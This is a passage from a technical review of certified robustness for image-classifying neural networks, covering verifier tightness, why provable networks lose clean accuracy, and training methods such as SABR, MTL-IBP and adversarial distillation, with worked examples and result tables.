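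On CIFAR-10, the same approach is much less successful. At 2/255, the network trained without the stability loss had 64.64% clean accuracy, 51.58% accuracy under PGD and 45.53% proved robust. Adding the stability loss lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points and raised the proved share by only 0.4 points. At 8/255, it raised the proved share from 7.09% to 20.27%, but clean accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. That 10-point drop is accuracy lost to provability, and the interval bounds in the stability loss make this method related to certified training.

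Larger networks were harder to verify. On MNIST at radius 0.3, a larger network trained with the stability loss withstood PGD on 93.25% of images, against 92.05% for the small one, but was proved robust on only 59.60%, against 80.68%. CNN7 is larger still, and an L1 penalty doesn't solve the problem, since De Palma's CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 already had one, with the same weight that Xiao and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

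### The limit of treating neurons one at a time

The other way to strengthen a verifier is to compute tighter bounds, so that it has to split fewer neurons. Most fast verifiers replace each unstable ReLU with a simple region that contains its true graph. The smallest convex region is a triangle, bounded below by 0 and by the neuron's input and above by a straight line. A small example shows why even these triangles can be too loose. Take

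z = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

with both inputs between −1 and 1, and suppose the goal is to prove that z < 2.5. The true maximum is 2. If both neurons are active, z = 2·x1, which is at most 2, and if only one is active, its input is at most 2. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron by 2 and gives z ≤ 4. The triangles cap the neurons at (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 and (x1 − x2 + 2)/2, which add up to x1 + 2, so they prove only z ≤ 3. Without splitting, no method that treats each neuron separately in this way can do better.

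Real networks have the same problem on a larger scale. Salman and colleagues (2019) unified methods of this type in a single framework and found, in extensive experiments, a barrier to how tight their bounds can be. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) cites this barrier as a reason to use a different kind of bound. The barrier applies to the bounds alone, and a verifier can get past it by splitting neurons or by using constraints that relate neurons to one another.

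Semidefinite programming takes the second route. It describes a ReLU with input s and output y by the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ s and y(y − s) ≤ 0, which together leave y = ReLU(s) as the only possibility. In the example, call the two outputs y1 and y2. Adding their quadratic constraints gives

y1² + y2² ≤ x1(y1 + y2) + x2(y1 − y2)

If p is y1 + y2 and q is y1 − y2, the left side equals (p² + q²)/2, and the right side is at most p + |q| because the inputs lie between −1 and 1. So p²/2 − p is at most |q| − q²/2, which never exceeds 1/2. This gives p ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which proves z < 2.5 without splitting anything. The bound is better because the combined constraint accounts for the inputs the two neurons share.

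Earlier semidefinite verifiers needed memory proportional to the fourth power of the number of neurons, or roughly 10 petabytes for a 10,000-neuron network. Dathathri and colleagues reduced this to memory proportional to the number of neurons. Their method gives every constraint a non-negative multiplier and adjusts the multipliers by gradient steps. Any such multipliers give a valid bound, so the solver can stop at any time. Each step takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network.

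None of the tested networks were trained to be verifiable. CNN-A has about 200,000 parameters and CNN-B about 2 million. In the table, "Adv" means adversarial training, "Mix" means a mixture of standard and adversarial training, and the linear method uses the triangles.

| Network | Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Proved, linear | Proved, semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
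| CNN-A-Adv | MNIST, 0.1 | 99.1 | 95.2 | 0.4 | 87.8 |
| CNN-A-Mix | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 74.2 | 53.0 | 5.8 | 39.6 |
| CNN-B-Adv | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 80.3 | 64.0 | 2.2 | 32.8 |

The linear method proves almost none of the pictures robust on any of the three networks. The semidefinite method proves most of the pictures that survive PGD on both CNN-A networks, and about half of them on CNN-B. A near-zero certified accuracy can therefore come from the verifier alone, which supports the argument for stronger verifiers.

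But the method takes up to three hours per image on these convolutional networks. The undecided share also grows with network size, from 13 points for CNN-A on CIFAR-10 to 31 for CNN-B. Dathathri and colleagues found in preliminary tests that this share grew further on larger networks. CNN7, with more than 10 million parameters, is at least five times the size of CNN-B.

### Verifiers since 2020

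Newer verifiers have gone further on the same CNN-B network by returning to branch and bound and adding cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the bounds without excluding any real counterexample. GCP-CROWN, an earlier verifier of this type, gets its cutting planes from a general mixed-integer solver, which often finds none in time on a large network. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) derives cutting planes from the branch-and-bound search instead.

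Suppose the verifier has proved robustness for the piece in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on. If the switches z1 and z3 equal 1 when their neurons are on, this means

z1 + z3 ≥ 1

An ordinary search uses that proof only to discard one piece. The new method, BICCOS, applies the constraint to every remaining piece, including those where the verifier hasn't yet split either neuron. It also tests whether the proof still works with fewer neurons fixed, since a constraint on fewer neurons rules out more of the search. Before the main search, it runs several shallow searches to collect constraints.

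On CNN-B-Adv, BICCOS proves 54.5% of pictures robust, compared with 49% for GCP-CROWN and 32.8% for the semidefinite method in 2020. About 64% survive PGD, so BICCOS proves roughly 85% of the pictures that could be robust. For this network, most of the apparent loss to provability in 2020 came from weak verifiers.

Even with a perfect verifier, though, CNN-B-Adv would be no better than the best certified CNN7 networks. At most about 64% of its pictures could be proved robust, and its clean accuracy is 80.3%. The best certified CNN7 networks have about 64% certified accuracy and 79% to 82% clean accuracy. This comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy CNN-B loses to provability, because a certified CNN-B might well be less accurate than a certified CNN7. But it does mean that better verification of small networks can't recover the accuracy that certified CNN7 networks lose. Recovering it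 would require a verifier that works on the adversarially trained CNN7, which has a clean accuracy of more than 88%.

The yearly verifier competition shows steady progress but no breakthrough of that size. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN, which includes BICCOS, came first, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The main new feature of α,β-CROWN in 2025 discards parts of the search space early and tightens the bounds on the rest. In one application, the verification of control systems, this cut both problem size and running time by more than half. In the worst case, halving the running time allows one more split within the same time limit.

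The competition isn't designed to measure certified accuracy on adversarially trained networks. A tool earns ten points for a proof or a counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. A benchmark's time limits can total at most six hours, or 3.6 minutes per picture for 100 pictures. De Palma allowed almost three times as long per picture and still proved only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures robust at 2/255.

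De Palma's verifier took its bounds from a 2021 version of the method behind α,β-CROWN, so that test doesn't show what the newest tools could do. Cutting planes might raise the 1.2% somewhat, but BICCOS improved on GCP-CROWN by 5.5 points on CNN-B-Adv, and a verifier would have to gain more than 60 points on CNN7 to match the certified networks. Until one does, anyone who needs proofs at this scale has to train the network differently and accept lower clean accuracy.

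## Why does making a network provable lower its clean accuracy?

For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) stays between 0 and 1. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from −1 to 0, then stays at 1 because both terms grow at the same rate. IBP bounds the terms separately, the first between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. It then subtracts them as if they could vary independently, which gives the looser range [−1, 2].

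The network 1 − ReLU(−x) computes the same function on these inputs. Since −x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does the output. IBP computes exactly these bounds, so it can prove that the output stays above −0.5, which it can't prove for ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x).

Provability depends on a network's weights as well as on the function it computes. For an adversarially trained network, there might be another network that makes the same predictions and is easy to verify. If such networks exist and training could find them, making a network provable wouldn't have to lower its accuracy.

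### Provable twins exist, but may be enormous

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network that stays within δ of f everywhere in the region. For this network and every box in the region, IBP's output interval extends at most δ beyond the true range of f over that box.

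The proof cuts f into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps. A ReLU clips each slice at its full height, so IBP's error on a slice is at most that height. For any one box, at most four slices contribute an error.

The PGD-trained CNN7's scores are continuous functions of the input image, so the theorem applies to them. It implies that some other network matches the CNN7's clean accuracy, and that IBP can prove this other network robust wherever a complete verifier could prove the CNN7 robust. Baader and colleagues conclude that if certified training doesn't find such a network, either the architecture is too small or the optimizer failed.

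The network's size could easily be the obstacle. The construction places its bumps on a grid, and a grid with only two points per pixel value has 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, points for CIFAR-10. A far smaller network may exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one that fits in CNN7. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to a broad class of other activation functions. It also shows that translating arbitrary networks into a form that IBP can analyse is NP-hard, a result that Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) cite in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*.

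### What exact bounds rule out

Mirman and colleagues also found limits that apply to networks of any size. Their example has three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with labels −1, +1 and −1. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so their neighbourhoods don't touch for any radius below 1. A network with one hidden layer can be robust at all of these radii, but IBP can't prove any single ReLU network robust at all of them.

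To see why, suppose such a network existed. Its output would have to be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a network gives two inputs the same output, there is an interval strictly between them whose IBP bounds include that output. Some interval inside (−1, 1) therefore has IBP bounds that include 0, so IBP can't prove that the output is positive there.

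Mirman and colleagues use this to explain why provable networks have low accuracy. That seems too strong, because the theorem rules out only a network that is provable at every radius up to the limit. At any single radius below 1, such as 0.99, the approximation theorem guarantees a provable network for the same three points. On CIFAR-10, distances measured by Yang and colleagues put the corresponding limit at 27/255, more than three times the usual radius of 8/255.

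For networks with one hidden layer, the limit is much stricter. If points on a line are 2 apart and have alternating labels, IBP fails for every such network at radius α once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, which is 12 points at α = 0.3. To alternate between labels, the network needs more and more neurons whose slopes cancel the earlier ones. IBP adds the absolute values of the slopes, so it misses the cancellation and its error grows along the line. Deeper networks can clip the error before it accumulates, so this theorem doesn't apply to CNN7.

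Tighter bounds remove some of these limits. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which piecewise linear functions can be represented by a network whose computed bounds are exact on every box. For functions of one input, IBP can be exact for any function that only rises or only falls, but not for |x|. CROWN's linear bounds and the triangle bounds can also be exact for convex functions such as |x|.

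With two inputs, even the triangles fail to give exact bounds for a function as simple as max(x, y), which equals y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs are between 0 and 1, the triangle's upper bound on the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2, so the upper bound on the output is (x + y + 1)/2. This reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. A different network doesn't help, because any ReLU network for max(x, y) reduces to this form near some point where x = y.

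Bounds that treat several neurons or inputs together can solve this case. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, add the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which holds because x is at most 1. The output is then at most y + 1 − y = 1, which is exact. They prove that every continuous piecewise linear function can be represented by a network for which such joint bounds are exact. Their general construction needs the exact answer in advance, so it isn't practical. They also prove that, for any fixed scheme of joint bounds, there are other networks on which the error is arbitrarily large.

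None of these limits establishes a minimum accuracy loss from certifiability for photographs, because a robustness proof only needs bounds tight enough to show that the correct label scores highest, not exact ones. But the theorems suggest that loose bounds leave fewer acceptable networks for training to find. For example, a convex function of one input with ten changes of slope can be built from one ReLU per change. Each ReLU can open to the left or to the right, so 1,024 networks compute the same function. The triangle bounds are exact for all of them, but linear bounds that always use 0 as the lower limit of an unstable ReLU are exact for essentially one arrangement.

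### How interval training restricts the weights

In a network of realistic size, IBP training tightens the bounds by changing the weights, and the change leaves less freedom to fit the data. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure this with propagation tightness:

tightness = half-width of the true output range / half-width of IBP's range

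A value of 1 means IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means its bounds are far too wide. The ratio is easiest to compute for a network without ReLUs. With two layers, the true half-width is |W₂W₁|ε and IBP's is |W₂||W₁|ε. IBP removes the minus signs before multiplying, so positive and negative terms can no longer cancel.

Suppose one layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next adds them to get 2x₁. If each input can move by ε, the output can move by at most 2ε. IBP gives each hidden value a half-width of 2ε and the output a half-width of 4ε, so the tightness is 1/2. A second such pair of layers lowers the tightness to 1/4, and ten pairs lower it to 1/1,024. Mao and colleagues prove that tightness also falls exponentially with depth in randomly initialized linear networks, and more slowly with width. This fits the enormous interval loss that De Palma and colleagues found in the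 untrained PreActResNet18.

IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign. In the example, x₂ reaches the output along one positive and one negative path, so the condition fails.

The condition severely restricts how inputs can affect outputs. If no weights are zero and brightening one pixel raises the score for "cat" but lowers the score for "dog", then brightening any other pixel must also move those two scores in opposite directions. No pixel can therefore be evidence for both animals over "ship" by raising both their scores. Each input's effect on each output has a sign, and in a network with d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of these d² signs can be chosen freely. For a network with 3,072 pixel values and ten labels, the number is 3,081 of 30,720.

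Real networks are less constrained than this. Their weights can be zero, and their ReLUs activate different neurons for different pictures, so the condition applies only to the paths active on a given picture. For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues therefore measure tightness locally, holding the active neurons fixed.

In experiments, training with interval bound propagation (IBP) raised tightness almost to 1. Methods that mix interval bounds with attacks raised it less and gave better networks. Training without IBP barely raised it and gave higher clean accuracy but less robustness. Making a network wider improved certified accuracy but making it deeper didn't, which fits with tightness falling exponentially with depth.

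### What the certified networks in CTBench look like

CTBench's six certified CNN7 networks differ mainly in how they use interval bounds, which makes them useful for comparing the restriction across methods. The table shows the networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, ordered by clean accuracy. TAPS uses interval bounds for the early layers and an attack for the rest, and STAPS combines TAPS with SABR. All values are in percent, and the last column is the estimated range for the share of unstable neurons.

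| Method | Clean accuracy | Proved by IBP | Proved by MN-BaB | Unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 54.22 | 55.99 | 0.97–1.26 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 49.92 | 57.11 | 1.16–1.69 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 28.22 | 61.27 | 1.00–1.68 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 0.72 | 64.21 | 1.32–2.64 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 12.12 | 63.61 | 1.37–2.82 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 0.62 | 64.41 | 1.53–3.42 |

IBP can hardly verify the networks with the highest clean accuracy. Training with MTL-IBP instead of plain IBP adds 11 points of clean accuracy and removes nearly all the interval proofs, but branch and bound proves more than enough inputs robust to replace them. Much of the accuracy lost in plain IBP training is therefore lost to make the network provable by the loosest verifier, and a network doesn't have to lose it if a stronger verifier will check it.

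Tightness follows the same pattern. Mao and colleagues found a perfect negative correlation between tightness and certified accuracy across methods at the smaller radius on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the best networks there had a tightness close to 0. At the larger radii, all the networks were much tighter. The correlation was no longer clear, and networks of similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy. Relaxing the interval bounds seems to help reliably only when the box is small.

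But tight interval bounds can't explain why the MTL-IBP network at 2/255 still has almost 10 points less clean accuracy than the PGD network, because the MTL-IBP network's bounds are loose. A likelier reason is that branch and bound needs the network to have few unstable neurons. On MNIST at radius 0.1, adversarial training with EDAC left about three times as many unstable neurons as IBP training did, and the results on CIFAR-10 were similar. Each unstable neuron lets the network respond differently to different pictures in the same box, so removing them makes the network closer to a linear function around every picture.

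The choice of weight penalties also suggests that certified training restricts the network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all six certified methods in CTBench did best with no L1 penalty, while PGD and EDAC used one. At 2/255, PGD used a penalty 4 to 20 times as strong as those of the certified methods. If the certified loss already regularizes the network heavily, an extra penalty would help little.

Evidence about inactive neurons is more mixed. A neuron that stays off throughout the box outputs exactly 0, with no width for IBP to propagate, so interval training tends to switch neurons off. This reduces the network's capacity, which could lower accuracy, but on MNIST at 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP and were still more accurate. At 0.3, they kept more neurons active than IBP. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods kept more neurons active at the larger radius, which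 Mao and colleagues consider an unsolved problem. The number of active neurons alone doesn't predict clean accuracy, though a network may need to be able to keep more of them active when the task is harder.

The six networks also fail on many of the same pictures, which suggests that some pictures are hard to certify whatever the method. At 8/255, the verifier could not prove any of the networks correct and robust on 5,206 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. If their failures were independent, the expected number would be 766. At 2/255, the number was 2,350, compared with an expected 35. The methods share an architecture, training data and interval bounds, so some overlap is unsurprising, but similar overlaps appeared between CNN7 and a smaller network on MNIST.

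Strong regularization isn't harmful on every kind of input. On digits with corruptions such as blur and noise, certified networks often kept more of their clean accuracy than standard networks did. They did worse when the brightness changed, and so did adversarially trained networks.

### Why tighter bounds often train worse

Training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks, even though loose interval bounds restrict the weights so much. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) explains this by the continuity of the training loss (small changes in the weights never make the bounds jump) and its sensitivity (how sharply the bounds respond to such changes).

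CROWN's bounds can jump when the weights change only slightly. For an unstable ReLU with input x between l and u, CROWN uses a lower line of either 0 or x, usually whichever encloses the smaller area. If l = −1, the line switches from 0 to x as u rises past 1, and its lowest value drops from 0 to −1. The gradient doesn't show that this jump is near. IBP's bounds don't jump, because IBP combines only sums, absolute values and ReLUs, which are all continuous.

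DeepZ, another linear relaxation, is continuous but very sensitive. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* found this high sensitivity very early in training on MNIST, which would explain why DeepZ trains badly despite its tight bounds. A gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, and a highly sensitive loss can look quite different after a single step. IBP is the only common relaxation that is both continuous and fairly insensitive. In 2021, Lee and colleagues gave a related explanation, that tighter relaxations make the loss less smooth.

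On this view, part of the accuracy lost to provability comes from the optimizer. Networks with tight bounds and higher accuracy may exist within CNN7, but gradient descent can't reach them. Balauca and colleagues tested this idea in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2025) by replacing the loss at one set of weights with its average over randomly perturbed weights. The average changes smoothly even where the original loss jumps, which makes tight relaxations usable for training. However, in their review of the field for CTBench, Mao and colleagues still describe interval bounds (IBP) as the most effective ones to train with.

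The paradox also depends on the radius, and tighter bounds can train better when the box is small. In CTBench, CROWN-IBP, which uses tighter bounds than plain IBP, had higher certified accuracy on TinyImageNet (22.14% against 19.82%) and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (57.11% against 55.99%), but lower certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (32.59% against 35.28%). CROWN-IBP also had higher clean accuracy at the two smaller radii, though by only 0.11 points on CIFAR-10.

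### Radius, shape and margin

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, looked for properties of the task that widen the gap between adversarial and certified training. They compared adversarial training against four certified methods: IBP, Fast-IBP (IBP with better initialization and a shorter schedule), CROWN-IBP, and COAP, which uses the DeepZ relaxation and has the tightest bounds of the four. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a residual network on CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet on TinyImageNet, and measured robustness with a strong version of AutoAttack.

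They tested perturbations under two kinds of limit. The first was the usual limit on each pixel, with radii of 0.1 on MNIST, 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet. The second was an ℓ2 limit, which restricts the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed pictures, with radii of 0.75, 36/255 and 5/255 respectively. The table gives the largest gaps, in percentage points, that they report between adversarial training and the best certified method at these radii.

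| Dataset | Gap in clean accuracy | Gap in accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 15 |
| TinyImageNet | 35 | 20 |

These are upper figures across both kinds of perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the 25-point gap matches the detailed results for the ℓ2 limit. Under the per-pixel limit, the gap grew from about 17 points at 2/255 to 26 at 4/255 and 30 at 8/255. On MNIST under the per-pixel limit, the best certified network withstood attacks slightly better than the adversarially trained one.

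COAP had the best results of the certified methods at 2/255, where it misclassified about a third of clean CIFAR-10 images. At 8/255 it misclassified 73%, compared with about 54% for Fast-IBP. The tightest bounds therefore trained best for small perturbations and worst for large ones, which is the same dependence on radius as in CTBench, but stronger. COAP was also the best certified method for the ℓ2 limit on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

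The gaps are larger than what networks lose to provability today, because the study doesn't include the newer methods SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP. A CNN7 trained with MTL-IBP loses only about 10 points of clean accuracy to provability on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 11 on TinyImageNet. The architectures differ, so the newer methods may not account for the whole improvement.

To find out what drives the gap, De Bartolomeis and colleagues varied one property of the task at a time, using COAP as the certified method. They used CIFAR-10 and an artificial task in which the network has to tell which of two concentric spheres in ten dimensions a point lies on. The difference between the two radii is the margin between the classes. The network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons and was trained on 500 points.

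- **Radius.** The gaps in clean accuracy and in accuracy under attack both grew steadily with the ℓ2 radius, on the spheres and on CIFAR-10.
- **Shape of the perturbation set.** The attacker could move an input only along one of k random perpendicular directions, by up to a fixed distance. A larger k makes it likelier that one of them points towards the boundary between the classes. With the most directions, the gap in clean accuracy reached 25 points on the spheres and 15 on CIFAR-10.
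- **Margin.** As the spheres moved closer together, the gap in clean accuracy grew to 30 points. No one can change the margin of CIFAR-10 in this way, so this result comes only from the artificial task.

In the second experiment, searching along a few lines finds the worst perturbation exactly, so a weak attack can't have distorted the robustness results.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that unstable neurons connect all three effects. A larger radius, a smaller margin or a better-aimed attack forces the network to bend its decision boundary more sharply near the data. This takes more linear pieces, and so more neurons that switch on or off within the box. Convex relaxations are loosest at those neurons, so during training the overestimated box can cross the true boundary and penalize the network for correct predictions. The number of unstable neurons, added up over training, rose in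 all three experiments.

This evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, because they couldn't change the number of unstable neurons while keeping everything else fixed. Across the methods in CTBench, networks with more unstable neurons have higher clean accuracy, which is the opposite correlation. The two patterns are compatible if harder tasks need more unstable neurons and certified training suppresses them. A method that suppresses fewer would then lose less accuracy.

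The ReLU-stability loss of Xiao and colleagues is closer to a direct test, because it penalizes unstable neurons and otherwise leaves adversarial training unchanged. It lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by 10 points, which supports the idea that removing unstable neurons reduces accuracy, at least on a small network. However, the loss uses interval bounds, which may also have restricted the weights in other ways.

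## How much of the certifiability cost can better training remove?

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training a CNN7 with MTL-IBP instead of plain IBP cuts the certifiability cost from 21 points to 10. More than half of the certifiability cost under IBP at this radius therefore comes from the training method. Newer methods have cut the cost further at small radii but have barely changed it at 8/255.

### Small boxes and mixed losses

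IBP training penalizes a network for worst cases that interval arithmetic predicts but no input produces. In the earlier example, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) never falls below 0 for x between −1 and 1, but IBP's lower bound is −1. If this expression is the correct label's logit minus the only other label's logit, the cross-entropy loss for a difference of m is log(1 + e^(−m)). The true worst-case loss is then 0.69, but the loss computed from IBP's bound is 1.31.

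SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids much of this error by applying IBP to a small part of the box. It runs an attack, then draws a box of radius λε around the point the attack finds, where λ is between 0 and 1. If the small box would extend beyond the full one, SABR moves its centre inwards. In the example, the attack finds the worst point, x = −1. With λ = 0.1, the small box runs from −1 to −0.8. The second ReLU is always off there, so IBP's lower bound on the lead is 0, which is exact.

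SABR's loss ignores the rest of the full box, so it may be lower than the true worst-case loss. This doesn't make the proofs unsound, because a verifier checks the full box after training. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compared the two losses on a small convolutional network. SABR's average error in estimating the worst-case loss was a sixth of IBP's, and the network trained with SABR had higher clean and certified accuracy. The paper suggests that IBP underestimates how robust the network already is, so training uses capacity that could have gone into accurate predictions.

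MTL-IBP keeps the full box but gives the interval loss only part of the weight:

L = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_IBP

L_adv is the loss on the attacked picture, and α is between 0 and 1. In the example, α = 0.5 gives a loss of 1.00. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) introduced MTL-IBP and two variants. CC-IBP mixes the leads before computing the loss, which gives 0.97 in the example, and Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses, which gives 0.95.

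The variants differ more when the interval bounds are loose. If the attack loss is 0.5 and the interval loss is 50, MTL-IBP with α = 0.01 gives a combined loss of 0.995, almost twice the attack loss, while Exp-IBP gives 0.52. Exp-IBP therefore needs a larger α to have the same effect.

De Palma and colleagues call a loss expressive if a single parameter can move it continuously from the attack loss to the interval loss without the loss ever decreasing. Their own three losses meet this definition, and so does SABR, with λ as the parameter. They argue that covering this range matters more than the loss's exact formula. When they carefully tuned all four losses on TinyImageNet and ImageNet64, the results were fairly similar.

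IBP-R, which adds a penalty for loose bounds to adversarial training, isn't expressive in this sense. In runs by De Palma, it came within half a percentage point of MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, in both clean and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, its best published certified accuracy is 27.55%, compared with 35.44% for MTL-IBP. Being able to move all the way to the interval loss seems to matter mainly at large radii.

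### Turning the interval loss up and down

Varying only α in MTL-IBP is the best-controlled experiment available on the certifiability cost, because the architecture, data, schedule and initialization stay the same. MTL-IBP is adversarial training at α = 0 and pure IBP training at α = 1.

De Palma and colleagues ran this experiment on CIFAR-10 and evaluated the networks on the first 1,000 test images. Clean accuracy fell steadily as α rose. Certified accuracy under branch and bound changed less regularly, and in some settings rose and then fell. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports a similar curve on TinyImageNet for AD-CERT, a method that also mixes in an interval loss with weight α. As α fell from 0.05 to 0.0005, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply.

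Lowering α to the value where certified accuracy peaks improves both clean and certified accuracy, so the clean accuracy lost at higher settings is avoidable. Lowering α further trades certified accuracy for clean accuracy.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an α of about 0.5 gave the best balance for all three of De Palma and colleagues' losses. At 2/255, the best α was between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, around 0.01 for CC-IBP and close to 0.1 for Exp-IBP. The larger radius needs a larger α because branch and bound is less effective there and can't make up for loose bounds. At 8/255 with α = 0.5, interval arithmetic alone proves 34.61% of images robust, and branch and bound raises this only to 35.44%. The network therefore has to be almost as easy to verify as one trained with pure IBP.

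The best α also depends on the verifier. The share of images that interval arithmetic can prove robust usually keeps rising with α, although MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP were exceptions at 8/255. Someone without enough compute for branch and bound generally has to use a larger α and accept lower clean accuracy.

A sweep over α can overstate the accuracy lost to certifiability, because the other settings usually suit only one value of α. Kaulen and colleagues trained MTL-IBP with 20 values of α between 10⁻⁶ and 1, keeping the other settings at the values De Palma and colleagues had published. They compared these networks with others for which they tuned all the settings together. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, some of the jointly tuned networks were better than any from the sweep.

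Besides the interval loss, the larger radius of MTL-IBP's training attack also lowers clean accuracy. At 2/255, CTBench ran the attack over twice that radius, and Kaulen and colleagues' search settled on about the same setting. The clean accuracy of a PGD-trained CNN7 falls by 10 points between 2/255 and 8/255. If it falls evenly over that range, doubling the attack radius to 4/255 would by itself lower clean accuracy by about 3 points, a third of MTL-IBP's 9.85-point certifiability cost. This loss still counts toward the certifiability cost because CTBench chose these settings for certified accuracy, but loose interval bounds don't cause it.

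SABR and TAPS were designed on the assumption that a loss closer to the true worst case trains a better network. To test this, De Palma and colleagues set aside a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained networks on the rest with five values of α at each radius. They estimated the worst-case loss on 100 of the held-out images by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per rival label. They counted the network with the lowest sum of ordinary and estimated worst-case loss as the best, and it was not always the one whose training loss was most accurate. At 2/255, training losses that overestimated the worst case did better. At 8/255, losses below the estimate did better, but the estimate may itself be too high, so that result is less clear.

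### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Distillation lets a certified network learn from a more accurate, adversarially trained one. In CC-Dist, De Palma's version, the student imitates the teacher's features, which are the values in the last hidden layer. The teacher computes its features from the unaltered picture, and the student has to produce similar ones throughout the box.

CC-Dist approximates this requirement in the same way that CC-IBP approximates the worst-case loss. Suppose the teacher's value for one feature is 1, the student's value under attack is 0.8, and IBP bounds the student's value between 0 and 3. With α = 0.01, CC-Dist moves 1% of the way from 0.8 towards each bound, which gives 0.792 and 0.822. The penalty is the squared distance from 1 to the farther of these values, 0.792, which is about 0.043. With α = 1, the farther value is 3 and the penalty is 4.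 The training loss is the CC-IBP loss plus a weighted sum of these penalties.

Averaged over six runs, distillation raised CC-IBP's clean accuracy by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 2.6 on TinyImageNet and 2.2 on ImageNet64. It also raised certified accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points in these settings. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy rose by 1.1 points and certified accuracy hardly changed.

AD-CERT, the method from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, makes the student imitate the teacher's output probabilities instead:

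L = (1 − α)·KL(teacher on the unaltered picture ‖ student on the attacked picture) + α·L_IBP

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Minimizing it has the same effect as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. If the teacher gives the right label 80% and a rival 10%, the student's ideal logit lead over that rival is log 8, or about 2.1. With ordinary labels, a larger lead always lowers the loss, so there is no finite target. The paper suggests that having a finite target makes the loss smoother and certified training easier, but doesn't test this explanation directly.

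The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, for students and their teachers. The last column is the teacher's clean accuracy minus the student's.

| Setting | Method | Teacher | Student | Student, certified | Difference in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 88.23 / 73.26 | 81.55 / 70.71 | 64.60 | 6.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 88.67 / 72.41 | 79.21 / 68.39 | 65.08 | 9.46 |
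| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 78.16 / 41.62 | 55.13 / 36.80 | 35.52 | 23.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 73.55 / 41.99 | 53.69 / 36.69 | 35.84 | 19.86 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 47.18 / 34.17 | 43.78 / 32.30 | 27.88 | 3.40 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 46.78 / 33.16 | 40.06 / 31.14 | 28.19 | 6.72 |

At 8/255, AD-CERT's student is less accurate than CC-Dist's, so the smaller difference between AD-CERT's teacher and student comes from a less accurate teacher. In all three settings, CC-Dist has higher clean accuracy, while AD-CERT certifies slightly more inputs.

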